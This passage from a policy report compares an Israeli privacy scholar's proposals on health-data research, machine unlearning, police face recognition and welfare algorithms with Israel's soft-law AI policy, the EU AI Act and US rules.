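Medical research has the same problem with consent. A hospital may hold records from hundreds of thousands of patients, some of whom have moved or died, and a study that includes only those who reply to requests for consent may produce biased results. Shmerling Magazanik's institute supported a detailed alternative for this kind of research.

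In January 2020 ITPI commented on draft patient rights regulations from the Ministry of Health, which would govern researchers' access to digital health records. The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Patient Rights Regulations Memorandum* calls the draft constitutional and proportionate, and recommends safeguards that would work roughly like this:

1. A researcher applies to the health organisation that holds the records and explains the purpose.
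2. An internal board of experts and public representatives assesses the risk. It approves the request only if the expected benefit to health or knowledge is greater.
3. The organisation supplies only the data that the study needs, and uses anonymisation and encryption to make it harder to identify patients.
4. The researcher works on a virtual platform that the organisation controls. Data leaves the platform only if the study can't be done there and promises considerable health benefits.
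5. A contract binds the researcher, and the organisation enforces it with sanctions.

The virtual platform is probably the strongest of these protections. Anonymised health records can still identify someone with a rare disease or an unusual combination of treatments, and once a copy leaves the hospital, nobody can reliably get it back. The platform also constrains companies such as Teva, one of ITPI's funders, which might prefer their own copy.

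At a roundtable that ITPI held in December 2019, shortly before it filed its comments, researchers objected that anonymisation and encryption make it difficult to connect a patient's records, and that AI research needs large amounts of data and can't work within tight limits. They also complained that researchers had to be Israeli and work in Israel, which hindered international projects. Health professionals found the rules hard to navigate and wanted one central state system for all the data. Central storage would spare researchers from applying to several boards, but a single breach could then expose the data of most people in the country.

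Policymakers at the roundtable pointed out that the draft did not rank information by sensitivity and needed an appeal mechanism. The boards also sit inside the organisations that hold the data, and a hospital that hopes to gain money or prestige from a study is not a neutral judge of its risks. ITPI describes the final balance as what "we are willing to risk" in return for an expected benefit. Patients carry most of that risk, but under these safeguards the board decides whether to accept it.

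Shmerling Magazanik returned to the subject in her 2021 comparison of national policies and in her report on the OECD–Israel workshop of 19 and 20 January 2021, held as the pandemic was increasing governments' interest in health data. The 2025 OECD article she wrote with Girot and Sutherland goes furthest on consent. The legal basis it proposes would fill the gap in Israeli law for health research in the public interest, but it doesn't show that she would allow a shop to train a model on its customers' orders.

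### The same words with different meanings

The OECD report that she helped to draft in 2024 deals with AI in general. The OECD staff took its five AI principles and looked for matching ideas in its privacy guidelines, which date from 1980. The match is uneven:

| AI principle | What privacy law contributes | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being | Experience in weighing social benefits against intrusion | Jobs and the environment are mostly outside privacy law |
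| Human rights, fairness and privacy | Lawful grounds, limits on purpose and quantity of data, individual rights | The two fields define fairness differently |
| Transparency and explainability | Duties to inform people and help them challenge decisions | Explanations that help developers improve a model |
| Robustness, security and safety | Duties to protect data from loss and misuse | Robust models often need large datasets, but privacy law limits collection |
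| Accountability | Risk assessments and privacy management programmes | Privacy programmes do not yet follow an AI system from design to retirement |

AI specialists usually judge fairness by a system's results. They call a face recognition program unfair if it makes more mistakes with women or people with dark skin, but see a technical fault if it makes more mistakes with people who wear glasses. Privacy specialists also object to discrimination, but they think fairness also covers how an organisation treats people when it collects and uses their data. The organisation should not deceive them, exploit its greater power or use their data in ways they would not reasonably expect.

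A lender could satisfy one definition of fairness and violate the other. Suppose its model is equally accurate for men and women, but the lender trained it on private messages that customers did not know the lender was reading. An AI specialist who tested only the results would find the model fair, but a privacy regulator would not.

"Transparency" causes similar confusion. AI specialists use it to mean information about how a system works and when people are dealing with one, and they often treat explainability separately. In privacy law, transparency is a duty to tell people what an organisation will do with their data, normally by the time it collects the data, and the term also covers explanations of automated decisions. A developer could publish a long technical description of a model and still break the law by not telling people that their data was used to train it.

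The OECD hopes that the two groups will learn from each other, and concludes that AI development is "mainly compatible" with privacy rules. Its report includes some evidence against this conclusion. Methods that make a model more resistant to attack can make it easier to identify people in the training data, as can some methods for explaining a model's decisions. Better cooperation between specialists will not remove these conflicts, because improving one protection weakens another.

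### Deleting a person from a trained model

Suppose a woman described her illness on a public forum, and a developer trained a chatbot on the forum's posts. She now asks the developer to delete her data.

The developer first has to find her posts in a huge mass of unsorted text, where she may appear under a nickname. It can then delete them from the training data, but the chatbot does not look up that data when it answers. Training has already adjusted the model's internal numbers, partly in response to her posts. Even after the deletion, an outsider can sometimes work out that a model learned from a particular person's data. Ynetnews' *How AI threatens our privacy* reports that the PPA also warns the public about models that retain data.

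The developer could retrain the model without her posts, which would remove their influence but could mean repeating a very expensive process for one person. It could also try "machine unlearning", which the OECD describes as an emerging field. This alters the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the posts. A third option is to delete the whole model. The OECD asks whether a model should be deleted when removing or correcting the data is impossible in practice, but doesn't answer the question.

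Prevention may be easier. With differential privacy, a developer adds random noise during training so that including or excluding any one person's data barely changes the model. The model then holds little about the woman that anyone could extract, although the noise can make it less accurate. This would not help if the chatbot invented an illness for her, because the training data might contain no false record to correct.

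In Israel she would also have no general right of erasure. Under Amendment 13, however, the head of the PPA can ask a court to order the deletion of data used for the wrong purpose. The court must be satisfied that the violation is serious, that no milder measure would work, and that the violation would do more harm than the order. It is unclear whether "data" here includes a trained model. If it does, a judge would probably refuse to destroy a widely used chatbot over one woman's forum posts, but might well order the deletion of a model a company had built entirely from misused medical records.

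## How does her work compare with Israel's AI policy and with EU and US rules?

Shmerling Magazanik appears to have published nothing in her own name on Israel's December 2023 AI policy or on the EU AI Act. She left the Israel Tech Policy Institute (ITPI) in 2022, before the policy came out. ITPI's short guide to the policy, *Israel's New AI Policy*, has no named author and is not evidence of her view.

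There is slightly more on US law. Her IAPP profile lists a talk in Tel Aviv on 5 December 2022 called "U.S. Privacy: Mythical creature or real beast?", but doesn't describe its content. In their 2019 article, Shmerling Magazanik and Rosen mention that California had barred police for at least three years from using face recognition in body cameras. They attribute the ban to fears of constant surveillance and don't ask Israel to copy it.

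Her proposals can still be compared with the rules in Israel, the EU and the US. A match shows that her proposal and the law contain the same safeguard, but not whether she approves of the rest of the law.

### How Israel's policy works

Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology drew up *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) with the Ministry of Justice. The policy leaves AI regulation to the existing regulator in each field. It advises the government against a general AI law for now but recommends reconsidering this periodically.

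Suppose banks start using AI to decide who gets a loan. The banking regulator would find out how they use it and what could go wrong, such as discrimination against an ethnic group. It would then check whether banking, consumer and discrimination laws already deal with the problem. If they don't, it would prefer guidance, a voluntary standard or a supervised trial where that is enough. Riskier uses should have stricter rules. A coordination centre would advise the regulator and try to stop other regulators from making conflicting demands.

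The policy also contains six ethical principles, adapted from the OECD principles that Shmerling Magazanik later helped compare with privacy law. The six principles are not binding, and the ministry says they are not a tool for interpreting the law, so a rejected borrower would have to rely on older laws.

Supervised trials, or "regulatory sandboxes", can involve binding rules. Cahane and Sierra (2025), in *Nascent regulatory sandbox frameworks for AI in Israel*, describe a 2022 law that lets companies test driverless vehicles on public roads. A company needs a three-year permit, which can be extended to nine years in total. It must report safety incidents and run a control centre that can intervene at any time, and the authorities can suspend the permit. Israel's AI policy also suggests "reverse" sandboxes, in which regulators supervise a worrying technology more strictly while they learn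 about it.

Israel's AI policy covers only the private sector, so it does not apply to police cameras or welfare decisions, the two uses of AI on which she co-wrote detailed proposals.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The government has kept this approach while spending more on AI. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the programme's budget for 2021 to 2026 at about NIS 1 billion so far. Most of the programme's objectives concern computing power, research, skilled workers and the use of AI in industry and government. On regulation, the document refers back to the 2023 policy.

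In February 2025 more than 60 countries signed a declaration on responsible AI at a summit in Paris, but Israel, the US and the UK did not. Zamir-Yaffe, who heads AI work at the RISE Israel Institute, suspected in *Israel's AI dilemma* that Israel was following Washington without a strategy of its own. Zamir-Yaffe also noted that Israel had fallen from fifth to ninth in a global AI index, mainly because of low scores for government strategy.

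The government has since adopted a strategy. It announced a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office in October 2025, according to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*, and approved a national plan in June 2026. Ynet News' *Government Approves National Artificial Intelligence Plan* lists computing infrastructure, a quantum computer, a national AI institute and better public services among the plan's main elements. These are mostly things to build, and they do little to define what AI developers and users may not do.

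The most important new limit came from a Supreme Court ruling in March, in a case involving the municipality of Ramat Gan. According to the 2026 guide to Israel from Legal 500, a legal directory, the court held that officials may not rely blindly on AI output, and may not hand their discretion to an automated system when a decision affects someone's rights. In a guide published in May, the National Digital Directorate told public bodies to keep people actively involved.

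Israel still has no binding regulations specific to AI. Parliament has not passed the bills on deepfakes, and Legal 500 expects no general AI law within 12 months.

### The case for soft law, and its critics

The economic argument for the policy is that Israel depends on selling technology abroad. High-tech made up 18% of GDP and half of exports, according to 2023 figures cited by IAPP. The home market is small, so an Israeli company has to meet foreign rules anyway. If Israel passed its own AI law early and other countries then chose different rules, the company would have to comply with both. Guidance is also easier to revise than a statute when the technology changes.

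Shwartz-Altshuler, Cahane and colleagues, from the Israel Democracy Institute and two universities, criticized this argument in a Hebrew opinion on the draft policy in December 2022. They agreed that exporters have to meet foreign standards, but pointed out that those standards don't protect Israelis affected by products made only for the local market. They feared that Israel would become a "backyard" for testing systems that other countries forbid. They cited research by Yom-Tov and Ofran, who found that stricter privacy laws in the EU and California were associated with clinical trials moving to countries with weaker protection.

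That finding is only suggestive, because an association doesn't prove that the laws caused the move, and AI companies may behave differently from drug companies. The ministry can also reply that it wants Israeli rules to be consistent with those of leading countries. But Israel has already given people in databases that contain European data more privacy rights than other Israelis, so the scholars had reason to worry that the government would satisfy foreign partners first.

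They also said voluntary ethics could be a "fig leaf". A company has reasons of its own to make a product reliable, but a credit-scoring company may profit from discrimination that nobody outside the company can detect. Face recognition shows how little voluntary restraint can achieve. After IBM and Microsoft limited their sales to police, Clearview AI kept selling its product, and journalists found that law enforcement agencies in at least 24 countries had used it.

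The best reply is that ordinary law still applies when AI is governed by soft law. Israeli statutes already forbid discrimination in employment and services, and people can sue for negligence. But a victim has to discover the harm and prove its cause, which is difficult when nobody can see how the system reached its result. Galit Wellner, an adviser to the innovation ministry's own forum on AI regulation, argued in Calcalist's *The state is responsible for protecting citizens from AI* that the state has to protect people through regulation because they have almost no tools to prove such harm.

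The Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy institute, and the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center at the Hebrew University offered a more sympathetic criticism. They called the decision against a general law "rational and understandable" but were concerned that some systems would fall under several regulators and others under none. A general-purpose chatbot, for example, can give medical, financial and legal advice without clearly belonging to any one field.

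They proposed a national "regulator of regulators" that could issue binding instructions to the others and review their decisions. They also wanted all regulators to use the same three-step method:

1. Identify what is uncertain: whether existing law applies to the technology, whether applying it would serve the law's purpose, or whether the right body has the power and skill to act.
2. Decide whether to allow the technology while the facts become clearer, or to restrict or ban it at once because the known risk is serious.
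3. Extend the existing law, write new rules, or create a new regulatory system.

The ministry intends its coordination centre to address the gaps, but IAPP notes that the centre can't make decisions or enforce anything. IAPP also notes that many existing regulators may lack the skills to write AI guidance, and it expects foreign customers' contracts to influence Israeli companies more than the policy does. ITPI's guide adds that the government had not yet provided the money the centre was expected to need. A national regulator would have more power, but it would still need the same scarce experts.

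The Israel Democracy Institute scholars wanted to go further than Tachlith, with a general law as well as rules for each field. The general law would ban the most dangerous uses of AI and give rights to everyone affected by automated decisions. They accepted that a specialist regulator understands its industry better and can write more precise rules. They also wanted the Ministry of Justice to lead the work, because the innovation ministry exists to promote industry.

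Their objection to leaving out the public sector is the hardest to answer, because the state uses AI to make decisions that people cannot avoid by choosing another supplier. The ministry replied that a separate policy was coming, but the National Digital Directorate's guide appeared more than three years after the scholars complained. ITPI made a similar criticism in its guide and concluded that soft law "should not be a long term approach".

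### The same two uses under three systems

| | Live face recognition by police | Algorithm that decides welfare eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Outside the AI policy, and no statute specifically authorises it | Outside the AI policy, but the Supreme Court requires human review |
| EU | Banned, with exceptions that national law must authorise | Allowed as a "high-risk" use, with duties for supplier and public body |
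| US | No general federal statute, and state rules differ | Constitutional right to a fair procedure, but no general AI statute |

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, and its highest fines are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, as the law firm S. Horowitz's *Regulation After the Revolution* explains. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so the fines may do little to deter a police force.

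The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act as passed in 2024 set most high-risk duties, including those for welfare algorithms, to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to December 2027 at the latest, so they may not start on the original date.

### Police cameras

Under the EU Act, a member state may let its police use live face recognition in public to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of certain serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete all the data.

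The 2019 article has no equivalent of the judge. It also requires less checking of matches than the Act does. Shmerling Magazanik and Rosen want one human examiner, while the Act's high-risk rules normally require two trained people to confirm a match separately. Countries can waive this requirement for the police if they consider it disproportionate.

However, the article's "real danger" condition is stricter than the Act's rules. It would probably bar police from searching a crowd for someone suspected of illegal dumping that ended years ago. Under the Act, police could do so if the offence carries a long enough sentence, because the EU list of serious crimes includes some environmental offences.

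The article does not distinguish live searches from searches of recorded footage, so its conditions cover both. The EU ban covers only live use. Searches of recorded footage count as high-risk, and police need approval for many of them.

US rules on face recognition vary by state. Members of Congress proposed a federal moratorium in 2021, but it did not become law. Washington State requires a warrant or a court order for live identification, except in an emergency. California banned face recognition in body cameras from January 2020 until the ban expired on 1 January 2023. For those cameras, the ban was much stricter than the article, because neither danger nor a human check could justify using face recognition. But it did not cover fixed street cameras, which are the article's main subject.

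Israel has the largest gap between the article's conditions and the law. The Protection of Privacy Law has general rules on data security and on the purposes data can be used for, which match two of the conditions, but the police supervise their own compliance. *Revealed*, a February 2026 investigation by Shomrim, reports that the police were operating 6,600 cameras in public spaces and planned to add 5,000, including some with face recognition that no legislation had authorised. If Israel adopted the article's conditions as law, the police would have to meet a danger test and delete the facial data of people who produced no match. The Israel Democracy Institute scholars would go further and copy the EU ban, exempting only proportionate use by security agencies.

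### Welfare decisions

The EU Act treats software that grants, reduces or withdraws essential public benefits as high-risk. The supplier must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The public body must assess the system's effect on people's rights before using it, tell applicants about it and monitor how it works. Someone harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

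Much of this matches the testing and monitoring that Tamir and Shmerling Magazanik recommended in their 2020 review. The Act names automation bias, which they also warned about, and requires suppliers to help human overseers stay aware of it. The Act goes beyond the review by requiring a public register of high-risk systems and letting outside authorities inspect them.

The review goes further than the AI Act by calling for a full cost comparison before a ministry adopts AI, a preference for state-built systems and a non-digital alternative. A ministry could comply with the Act while buying an expensive system that serves people worse than its old staff did.

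US law is strongest on the right to challenge a decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. This requirement applies whether an official or a computer made the decision, so it fits the demand in the review for appeals even where software only gave advice. But a hearing comes after the system has produced its result, and many people never ask for one. The Arkansas ruling, for instance, came only after people had lost care.

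A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects and offer people a way to appeal. These requirements resemble the review's advice, but the memorandum does not bind the states, which run much of the American welfare system. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill that Congress did not pass, would have required companies to carry out impact assessments.

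Israel now comes closest to the review's rule that risk-prediction software should never decide alone. The EU Act requires human oversight but does not forbid a fully automated benefit decision, and the GDPR allows one if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The Ramat Gan ruling, as Legal 500 describes it, forbids officials to delegate their discretion where rights are at stake. A welfare ministry would probably break it by letting an algorithm refuse benefits without a real human decision. But the ruling does not require the ministry to test the algorithm first, so a social worker could conscientiously check each result and still be relying on a bad system.
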